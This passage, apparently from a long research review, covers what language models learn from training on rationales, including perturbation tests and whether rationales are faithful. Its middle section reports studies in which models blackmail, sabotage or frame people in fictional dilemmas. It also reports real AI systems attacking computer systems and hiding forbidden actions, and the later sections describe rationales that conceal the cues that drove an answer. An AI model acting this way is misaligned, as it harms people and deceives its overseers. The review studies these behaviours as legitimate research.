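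The scoring also favored Orca. It took the first capital letter of each reply as the answer, so a reply that opened with anything else was marked wrong. Vicuna scored 1.2% on a BIG-Bench Hard task with seven choices, where guessing gives 14%, so some of its low scores must be due to the form of its replies. Two of Orca's 16 system messages, used only for multiple-choice questions, told the teacher to state the correct choice first and then explain, which suits this scoring.

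In one experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Orca without the ChatGPT stage, and its AGIEval score fell from 41.7% to 37.2%. This shows the value of more data, perhaps with an easier teacher first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations because both versions trained on explained replies. A matched control would use the same questions and teachers but cut each reply down to its final answer. Even then, an average over thousands of tasks could hide large differences, since rationales helped on some of Ho and colleagues' tasks and hurt on others.

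Training a model on explanations of how to solve problems does not necessarily make it better at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) fine-tuned models on correct mathematical traces from QwQ-32B, which improved their problem solving but not their instruction following. Leaving reasoning out of the training can cause other problems. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning to follow instructions with its reasoning turned off, and its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose to 45.37%. But the model had raised its score by learning to satisfy demands about format while ignoring other instructions, and it sometimes wrote meaningless fragments. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies the related risk that reasoning models stop writing out their reasoning when fine-tuned on replies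 without traces.

### Teaching conduct by giving reasons

Instruction tuning also shapes how a model behaves, and an explanation can give the reasons for an action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests are fictional dilemmas in which the model works on its own and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

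The team generated similar dilemmas, had Claude respond to them, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it turned down the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehavior only to 15%. For another version, the team added an instruction to the prompt when generating Claude's responses and deleted it before training, much as STaR deletes the marked answer. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. Claude again turned down every unethical option, but it was more likely to reason about its values. Training on these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% with three times as much data. The team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses in each dataset and got similar results, so the difference did not come from the amount of data.

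This is close to a matched test because Claude refused in both sets of responses, but the plainer responses also gave reasons. In one plainer response, Claude runs a ship repair service and could sabotage a competitor, but after weighing its goals at length, it refuses because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a response written under the added instruction, Claude could falsify performance data. It considers its duty of transparency, then plans to document the situation, object openly and go through proper channels. The second response gives fuller ethical reasons but also shows a better course of action, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

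### Giving advice instead of acting

In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defense should be able to affect without human approval. Attacks move faster than staff can respond, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a number. It explains why operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should take part in the decision, and suggests speeding up approvals and limiting automatic action to cases where the effects are easy to reverse.

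Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misbehavior in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although Claude only gives advice in this data and never acts on its own. The improvement depended mostly on the last step of the process, in which Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so advice on difficult dilemmas did little by itself. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

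Training on the advice data also gave better results on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens. The dilemma dataset seems to have been the one with fuller ethical reasons. If so, good reasons for a narrow set of situations were not enough to improve the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader safety training.

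Models can also learn reasons from documents, rather than from example replies. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, some of which explain why a character acts as it does. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model learned the constitution's content less well when the same documents were turned into questions and answers. The team suspects that models are used to learning facts from documents, while training on replies full of unfamiliar claims may teach them to make things up. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Anthropic likewise reports that teaching a model the content of its specification, a document that sets out its intended behavior, improves how it generalizes from later alignment training.

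Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Some of Kutasov and colleagues' results support Lindsey. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Opus 4.5. But Lindsey was commenting on alignment training in general, not comparing examples with and without explanations. Training on fuller reasons can generalize better and still leave much misbehavior that three tests using fictional scenarios would not detect.

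### Which comparisons isolate the explanation?

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes besides the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad conversations and short answers (Gudibande and colleagues) | student, teacher | topic, length, amount of data |
| Vicuna and Orca | size and family of the student | questions, teachers, amount of data, reply format |
| Orca with and without the ChatGPT stage | student, explained replies | amount of data, teachers |
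| Refusals with and without the added instruction (Kutasov and colleagues) | student, kind of dilemma, refusal | what the model does instead |
| Advice and refusals (Kutasov and colleagues) | student, test | who faces the dilemma, how the replies were written, amount of data |
| Advice with and without the final rewriting (Kutasov and colleagues) | student, way of writing the questions | the advice itself |

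The Orca experiment without the ChatGPT stage doesn't test the effect of explanations, because both versions were trained on them. The comparisons between two kinds of refusal and between two versions of the advice come closest to isolating that effect. Both suggest that training on a good explanation helps more than training on a correct action with a weaker explanation. However, both comparisons used one company's models, and neither kept the recommended action the same word for word.

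A cleaner experiment would keep the refusal or advice the same in every version of a reply and attach sound reasons, irrelevant reasons of equal length, or no reasons. If irrelevant reasons worked as well as sound ones, the benefit would have to come from something other than the content of the reasons, such as their length or tone. Researchers have already run similar tests on mathematical rationales by scrambling their steps.

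## Must a rationale make sense to help the student?

Researchers use perturbation tests to find out which properties of a rationale matter. They spoil one property of every training rationale, leave everything else unchanged, and train a new student on the result. If this student does as well as one trained on the intact rationales, it didn't need that property.

The table uses the carpet problem to show four properties that such a test can damage. The target ends with the answer 149 in every case.

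| Damaged property | Rationale in the training target |
|---|---|
| None | The floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 already, so 165 − 16 = 149. |
| True content | The floor measures 11 × 15 = 702 square feet. Jesse has 38 already, so 702 − 38 = 591. |
| Order of steps | Jesse has 16 already, so 165 − 16 = 149. The floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. |
| Relevance | A train covers 60 miles in an hour, so in three hours it covers 3 × 60 = 180 miles. |
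| Style | 11 × 15 = 165; 165 − 16 = 149. |

The result has to be read against two other scores:

share of the benefit kept = (damaged − baseline) / (intact − baseline)

The baseline can be the untrained student or a student trained on answers alone, and the two can differ widely. It is also hard to damage only one property of a rationale. For example, deleting steps shortens the text, and shuffling words makes it hard to predict.

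### Scrambled words before and after the answer

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had Mistral-7B-Instruct write rationales averaging 36 tokens for multiple-choice questions. They trained three small student models with the rationale either before or after the answer, then repeated the training with the words of each rationale shuffled. The table shows the results for GPT-2. OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and QuaRel asks for comparisons, such as which of two surfaces has more friction.

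| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Shuffling cost almost nothing after the answer and was ruinous before it. The reason is what the student has to write during the test. For a question x, a rationale r and an answer a, the two arrangements train these probabilities:

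rationale first: p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

answer first: p(a | x) · p(r | x, a)

If the rationale comes first, the student must write its own rationale and then answer with that text in view. It can't learn to predict shuffled text, since 36 different tokens can be arranged in about 4 × 10⁴¹ ways, so it writes jumbled text and has to answer from that. If the answer comes first, the student gives it before writing any jumbled text.

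Part of the collapse probably comes from students failing to give a usable answer. QuaRel questions have two choices, so guessing gives 50%, but the three students scored between 20.5% and 45.3% when trained with shuffled rationales before the answer. In a related test, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many of the words in the rationales with a mask symbol. Students trained with these rationales before the answer often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

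A rationale placed after the answer still has to contain the right words to help the student much. The researchers estimated how strongly each token influenced the answer and kept only the top 15. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". GPT-2 trained with these words scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA, and 71.2% when they were shuffled. With 15 words chosen only for their similarity to the answer, it scored 63.8%, barely above training on answers alone, so the useful words are apparently those that connect the question to the answer.

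Extra computation before the answer did not explain the benefit either. Adding meaningless tokens there helped GPT-2 up to about 11 tokens, but never as much as a real rationale did.

These results do not show that working through a problem before answering is useless. In the published example, the rationale opens with "The answer is B because", so a student that writes the rationale first still states its answer before any reasons. The tasks also require little step-by-step reasoning. Ho and colleagues had found that rationales before the answer helped on tasks such as tracking objects but hurt on commonsense questions.

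### False numbers and disordered steps

Li and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write long traces and tested which parts of those traces mattered. They used 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, each followed by a clean solution. The table shows the student's average score on four mathematics tests after training on different versions of this data.

| Training traces | Average |
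|---|---|
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed, such as "wait" | 63.0% |

The untrained student's four scores average 54.2%, although the published table gives their average as 56.7%. Training on traces with wrong answers therefore kept about three quarters of the benefit, and training on traces with 70% of their digits randomized kept about two thirds. Small differences between these scores mean little, because a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points and removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do more harm than removing all of them.

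A rationale with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written rationales with wrong answers can train a student better than human-written ones, and attributed this to the model-written ones being closer to what the student would write itself.

The sudden drop between randomizing 70% and 100% of digits probably comes from how a student learns probabilities. A randomized digit still has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so at 70% the right digit appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies still gives the right digit the highest probability. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the student can't learn from their frequencies which one is right. The 70% result therefore shows that the student can learn from very noisy numbers, but not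 that it can do without correct ones. Lyu and colleagues' finding that deleting numbers and operators harmed students in mathematics also suggests that students need correct numbers.

The team next edited whole steps, leaving the clean solution after the trace intact.

| Change to the steps | One third of steps | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
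| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit, and replacing them left the student worse than before training. The replacements came from correct traces and usually kept the rationale the same length, so neither false statements nor missing text explains the decline.

Students trained on disordered traces still copied the style. After training on fully shuffled steps, more than 92% of replies opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Replies to AIME problems averaged about 18,000 tokens, compared with 13,000 after training on intact traces. Students trained on replaced steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The keywords were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, since students did almost as well without them and gained little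 from them when the steps were out of order.

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has very little effect. But how much of the trace is corrupted also matters. Replacing a third of the steps did no more harm than using traces with wrong answers, while randomizing every digit did more harm than any change to the steps. The position of a step may matter too. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* replaced parts of traces with text from a model that had not trained on them. Replacing the middle barely changed the probability of the original answer, but replacing the beginning or end lowered it.

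*The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with only ten training examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on worked solutions written by its instruction-tuned version.

| Ten training examples | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
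| Solutions with disordered steps | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7% |
| Answers only | 8.3% |

Wrong answers again did little harm, while disorder and mismatches removed much of the benefit. Measured against the untrained model, the mismatched solutions kept only about a third of the benefit. Most of their lead over answers alone comes from how badly the answer-only student did, having learned to skip the working.

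### Rationales for a different problem

The most surprising results come from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes of 30 × 30 cells. The models started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge of language or mazes. Each training example included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores promising cells first. The trace records each time the algorithm adds a cell to its list of candidates or finishes with one, along with the cell's estimated costs.

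For one student, the team swapped the traces between mazes, so that each trace was a proper A* search of a different maze, but the final path was still correct for the maze in the question. This student solved 83.3% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 79.9% for the student trained on correct traces and 10.0% for a student trained on answers alone. None of the traces it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving. After reinforcement learning, the two students that wrote traces reached 99.5% and 89.6% respectively.

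In a second experiment, on mazes that allowed loops, the student trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the other student. A repeat with different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%, so the result was not peculiar to one run.

Part of this lead may come from the difficulty of writing a correct trace. Across all test mazes, about a third of the traces from students trained on correct traces contained text that the checker could not parse as a search step. For students trained on swapped traces, the share was 10% in the first experiment and 4% in the second. A student trained on correct traces must write a longer search for a harder maze, while one trained on swapped traces can write a search of familiar length for any maze.

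Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the test on synthetic grade-school mathematics and found a limit. They also trained small models from random weights, on problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. The student trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly overall, but its accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations rose. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would get about 15% right, because the problems use remainders after division by 23 and zeros are common.

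The results differ again for pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes, with the A* traces written as English sentences. On mazes from the training distribution, it scored at least 98% under every condition. The table includes its results on a different kind of maze, where the scores are far enough below 100% to compare the conditions.

| Study | Student and test | Baseline | Correct rationales | Mismatched rationales |
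|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | fresh model, familiar kind of maze | 10.0% (answers only) | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Puduppully and colleagues | fresh model, up to 15 operations | about 15% (always zero) | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Puduppully and colleagues | fresh model, exactly 15 operations | about 15% (always zero) | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, new kind of maze | 78.2% (answers only) | 99.3% | 76.6% |
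| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 37.8% (untrained) | 64.0% | 46.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 54.2% (untrained) | 66.3% | 44.5% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3 results as largely consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped traces greatly improved the model, which had solved almost no mazes of these kinds before training. But training on answers alone improved it just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing for this student, while correct traces added 21 points on the new kind of maze. On cave-like mazes with open areas, however, the student trained on answers alone scored 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for the one trained on correct traces and 38.1% for the one trained on swapped traces.

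### True rationales that teach little

Relevant and true rationales don't guarantee a better student either. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* used three sets of reading questions. For each question, a program wrote a short rationale that named the question's type and quoted the fact needed to answer it. Another version had the wrong type and the wrong fact but still had the correct answer.

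| Student | Test | Answers only | Correct rationales | Incorrect rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

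CoTemp QA asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions. No type of target was best on all three datasets. The two small students did best on CoTemp QA with incorrect rationales, while the larger Llama did slightly worse with them. On bAbI, answers alone worked best.

The incorrect rationales did less damage than the researchers intended. On CoTemp QA, the small students trained on them still quoted the right fact for 57% and 74% of the test questions.

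The correct ones, for their part, left out much of the reasoning. One CoTemp question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The rationale labels the relation "during" and quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. It never compares the two periods, so the student must still learn to do that without written steps. This may be why the small students trained on correct rationales so often wrote a correct one and then a wrong answer. On CoTemp QA, this happened with 52% of Llama's correct rationales and 43% of Qwen's. (The paper calls these shares of all samples, but Llama named the right type of question in only 39% of them.)

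The study then compared these verified, program-written rationales with traces by DeepSeek-R1 that had reached the right answer. On CoTemp QA, students trained on R1's traces were the most accurate in every case except Qwen3-8B, and those trained on the verified rationales were generally the least accurate. Yet human readers rated the verified rationales between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and consistency with the facts, and R1's traces only between 3.3 and 3.5. The comparison doesn't show that errors or confusing text are useful, because R1's traces were also much longer and the two sources reasoned in different ways.

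### Why the tests seem to disagree

The results for scrambled words and disordered steps conflict less than they first appear to. When Wadhwa and colleagues put the rationale before the answer, scrambling its words severely hurt the student's performance, as disordering the steps did in the long traces. Scrambling was harmless only when the answer came first. Answering first worked because the student can answer a short commonsense question by recalling an association between a few words. In competition mathematics, later steps use results from earlier ones, so the student must write them in a usable order.

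Mild disorder in the traces does little harm, even in calculations. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled different proportions of the tokens within traces and tested the students on problems longer than any in training. With 10% shuffling, accuracy on 20-operation problems was 83.9%, compared with 83.3% for intact traces, although none of the generated traces passed the checker. With 30% shuffling, accuracy fell to 43.5%. As with the randomized digits, the student can apparently recover a pattern from damaged examples if enough of it remains.

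The results with swapped traces are harder to explain. A trace for another problem cannot supply the intermediate results, so the student has to find the answer without them. Puduppully and colleagues show how much this hurts performance as problems get longer. Mazes may be an exception because the answer is itself a long series of moves and the student can work out each move as it writes, whereas the answer to the grade-school problems is one number.

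Unrelated traces must have given something else to the fresh maze student, which scored only 10% with answers alone. They contain general information about how positions and moves relate, which a model with random weights has to learn from scratch. They also let the network compute over thousands of tokens before it outputs a path. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. Either would matter less to Qwen3-8B, which learned the task almost perfectly from answers alone.

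Consistency may also matter. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A student trained from scratch can learn to ignore the content of the traces if all of them are unrelated to their problems, but if some are relevant, it may learn to rely on traces that can mislead it. A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text that later sentences depend on earlier ones, which may be why replacing steps hurt Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct so badly. Each swapped maze trace was also coherent throughout, whereas the traces with replaced steps combined steps that didn't belong together.

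### Did the student already have the skill?

Pretrained students' tolerance for false rationales may be weak evidence of what a student needs in order to learn something new. These models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, so training on rationales may only elicit a skill they already have. If so, an example only has to show the student that it should write out its steps, and false steps can do this nearly as well as true ones.

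The ten-example results support this objection. Ten solutions are far too few to teach competition mathematics, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26 points, and adding more did not steadily improve it. The average score on four tests was 65.3% with ten examples from each problem source and at most 64.2% with larger sets of up to 2,500.

Li and colleagues found further support by giving models many attempts at each OlympiadBench problem before training them on long traces. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. After the training, one attempt was about as successful as 2 to 16 attempts had been before. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts before training, gained little. Students therefore benefited most when they could already reach the answers occasionally.

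The same ten solutions helped some other models only a little. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2% on six tests, and Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6% to 11.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't make use of the examples. But on four of the six tests, DeepSeek-Math scored exactly the same before and after training, so the training may hardly have changed what it wrote. The instruction-tuned versions of these two models scored 37.8% and 38.9%, so the base models could improve a great deal with other training.

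Elicitation cannot explain all the results. Models trained from random weights have no earlier skill to elicit, yet swapped traces still helped them with mazes. Among pretrained students, shuffled steps kept only about a sixth of the benefit of ordered ones. Shuffling should have made little difference if the student needed only a signal to write at length, so the examples must at least show a sensible progression. Qwen3-8B-Base also handled a new kind of maze better after training on correct traces than after training on answers alone, although its original training may have included mazes.

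How much it matters that a rationale makes sense also depends on what training comes next. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on solutions to GSM8K problems with injected errors. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After fine-tuning on intact solutions, the model solved 43.6% of problems. When every example contained an error, the average fell to 13.8%, partly because some examples had wrong final answers. The team then trained the fine-tuned models with GRPO on the original problems. All reached about 60%, and the average at each level of corruption was within half a percentage point of the result for intact solutions.

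Eight examples were enough to prepare the model for this second stage, each giving a false sum in the right layout, such as 655 + 115 = 26. GRPO then brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it started from intact GSM8K solutions and 35.0% without any fine-tuning first. Eight correct sums led to only 60.9%, but false sums are unlikely to be better in general, since correct ones did slightly better at several larger set sizes. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learned the layout from fine-tuning and how to work out the answers from reinforcement learning. Without the second stage, the student had no reward to correct the errors it had copied.

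## Does the student use the rationale it writes?

Experiments with damaged training rationales show what a student needs in order to learn, but not what a student trained on intact rationales does with the text it writes. Such a student could have learned any of three things from its teacher.

| What the student may have acquired | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The teacher's wording | Check whether the teacher or the untrained student was more likely to write each of its sentences |
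| Answers that depend on its written steps | Ask for an answer before and after the rationale, or change the rationale and see whether the answer changes |
| The teacher's sense of when to think longer | Compare the length of its rationales with the difficulty of the problems |

A student that had learned only the wording might write "wait, let me check" and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

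### Answers before and after the rationale

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, law school admission tests and science, among other subjects. They made each model answer immediately, then let it write a rationale, and measured its confidence after every step:

cᵢ = probability of the final answer, given the question and the first i steps

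If the rationale only justifies an answer the model has already chosen, c₀ is high and later values barely change. If the model needs the rationale to reach the answer, its confidence rises over the course of the rationale.

Three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their first answer in 65% of cases on average. Three instruction-tuned models did so in 25%, and two reasoning models trained with RL, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, in 24%. The students' confidence in their final answer also rose as they wrote, often sharply near the last step. They had therefore not settled on the answer in advance. (A student with the early-answer habit that hinted traces teach should show the jump much sooner.)

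The 65% partly reflects how bad the first answers were. The table shows accuracy before and after the rationale for three models of the same size.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | Law test, logic puzzles | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% | 36% → 47% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% | 38% → 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% → 87% | 40% → 93% | 40% → 64% |

The distilled student started at chance, which is 20% on CommonsenseQA. A random guess among five choices differs from the final answer 80% of the time, however much the rationale contributes. The student probably had the knowledge, because the instruction-tuned model, built from the same base model, scored 87% when it answered immediately. But the student had trained only on targets that put any reasoning before the answer, so it may never have learned to answer without reasoning first.

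The logic puzzles are better evidence that the rationale helps the student answer. Writing one barely improved the instruction-tuned model's score on these puzzles, but it raised the student's by 43 points and QwQ-32B's by 53. QwQ-32B must therefore have changed at least 53% of its answers on the puzzles, despite the low average for its group. Models trained with RL seem to rely on their rationales when a question requires it, whereas the distilled students relied on theirs even for easy questions.

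### Why reliance does not prove faithfulness

A model relies on its rationale if its answer depends on what the rationale says. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the carpet problem comes with a note that a professor thinks the answer is 181. The student writes that the floor measures 165 square feet, that Jesse has 16, and that 165 + 16 = 181. Without this text it might have answered 149, so it relied on the rationale. But it added instead of subtracting because of the professor, whom the rationale never mentions, so the rationale is unfaithful.

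Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested for this with two cues that pointed to a randomly chosen answer. One was a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, and the other was an answer field in what looked like the question's metadata. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its rationale acknowledged using the cue. Their scores correct for random switches, and the table averages them over CommonsenseQA and GPQA.

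| Models | Acknowledged the metadata | Acknowledged the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0% | 4% |
| Distilled | 11% | 42% |
| Reasoning, trained with RL | 54% | 41% |

The distilled students acknowledged the professor as often as the RL-trained models did, but they acknowledged the metadata much less often. Size may explain part of that difference. Both RL-trained models have 32 billion parameters, and the distilled student of that size acknowledged the metadata 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for the two smaller students.

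Reliance and faithfulness also did not always occur together within a single answer. In the two smaller students, confidence in the suggested answer often rose step by step through a rationale that never mentioned the cue. On GPQA, QwQ-32B's confidence in the suggested answer was instead high from the start and stayed high, although its rationale openly attributed the answer to the cue.

Some researchers use "faithful" in a weaker sense. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counts a student's rationale as faithful if a judge model finds that it supports the student's answer. The rationale for 181 would pass, since its last line gives that answer.

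RL does not guarantee faithfulness either. *RFEval* (2026) reports that RL-style training can reduce it, because the reward depends on the answer even when the reasoning is incoherent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models six kinds of cue and found that they acknowledged the cues at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. None of the 12 had learned by distillation alone, so the study does not show how often such students would acknowledge the cues.

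### Changing the rationale

A more direct test of reliance is to replace the rationale and see whether the answer changes. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced it with random reasoning on six mathematics and logic tasks per model. They separately added a false hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the answer would depend on the rationale and not on the hint.

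DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B met both conditions on five of the six tasks. Three students distilled from R1 each met them on three tasks, no better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Fu and colleagues conclude that RL improves the causal structure of reasoning but distillation does not.

Replacing the rationale significantly affected the students' answers in 17 of the 18 combinations of student and task, so they almost always used it. They fell short because the false hint also affected their answers in 9 of the 18, though its effect could be small. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the hint caused an average of 2.5% of the largest possible drop in accuracy, compared with 5.3% for the instruction-tuned model and 0.7% for R1.

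In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a misleading sentence to finished rationales, such as a claim that a reliable expert suggests B. They also fine-tuned models to memorize wrong answers to particular questions. Distilled models gave the suggested or memorized answer more often than RL-trained ones. They also more often wrote a rationale for the memorized answer, which means that they can make up reasons for an answer they already have.

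The groups in this comparison overlap because the RL-trained models included Qwen3, whose training also used on-policy distillation, according to Shrestha and Tessier. A cleaner result comes from an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama student that was trained further with GRPO on mathematics and logic questions. After this training, it followed the misleading sentence 25.9% of the time, down from 37.8%, and gave the memorized answer 26.2% of the time, down from 38.1%. RL seems to have made this student less easily misled by its text, but not necessarily more reliant on it, since following a stray sentence is also a way of relying on the text.

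### Does the student know when to think longer?

Reasoning models write more tokens for the kinds of problem that take people longest, according to an MIT News report on work by de Varda, Fedorenko and others. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether distillation passes on this pattern. The title's first phrase refers to someone who copies another city's way of walking and forgets their own.

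The study compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, six students distilled from it, six instruction-tuned counterparts of those students, and DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in long reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic in numbers and in words, syllogisms, logical consistency, relations such as "taller than", and everyday judgments about causes. The main measure was the correlation between the logarithms of a model's token count and the time people took.

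| Models | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Instruction-tuned counterparts | 0.53 |
| Distilled students | 0.34 |

The students were more accurate than their counterparts (90.0% against 85.7%), but the length of their reasoning followed human difficulty less closely.

Hu and colleagues also compared reasoning lengths within each type of task, the most direct test of whether a student has learned which problems its teacher reasons about for longer. The students' lengths had a correlation of 0.32 with R1's, compared with 0.39 for counterparts that had not trained on R1's traces. The difference could be chance (p = 0.09), but it gives no sign that the students had learned which problems R1 reasons about for longer. Their overall distribution of lengths did resemble R1's, however, so they wrote about as much as R1 in general.

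The study proposes a "Linear Inflation Law", in which a student writes about 2.44 times as much as its counterpart regardless of difficulty. That figure comes from comparing each model's average tokens divided by its accuracy, so it doesn't describe individual problems. The ratio also can't be exactly the same on every problem. If it were, the logarithm of the token count would rise by 0.89 on each one, and the correlation between that logarithm and human times would stay at 0.53. The correlation was 0.34, so the students must have lengthened some rationales much more than others.

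### Can credit assignment explain the loss?

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps contributed to a result. In their account, RL reinforces a long trace only if it helped the model reach a correct answer, so the teacher learns when extra reasoning is useful. Supervised fine-tuning gives equal weight to filler and crucial steps, so the student learns to write long traces without learning when the length helps.

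Part of this account fits RL as used for R1 poorly. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight, including filler. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a correct final answer does not guarantee that the steps before it mattered. R1-Zero's reward also did not penalize length, so the model had no direct incentive to be brief on easy problems. *When2Think* (2026) found that models trained with RL used more tokens than fine-tuned models of the same size on a set of grade-school problems, and attributes this to objectives that do not penalize token use.

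DeepSeek-V3 and the instruction-tuned models came fairly close to R1's correlation with human difficulty without its reasoning training, so the match does not require that training. A student could also, in principle, learn the match by imitation, because R1's traces already vary in length with difficulty. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) shortened traces according to the difficulty of each problem and trained students on them, first with fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization. The students' reasoning became up to 30% shorter with no loss of accuracy, and the paper concludes that models can learn how hard to think.

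Some of the drop may come from how the study ran the models:

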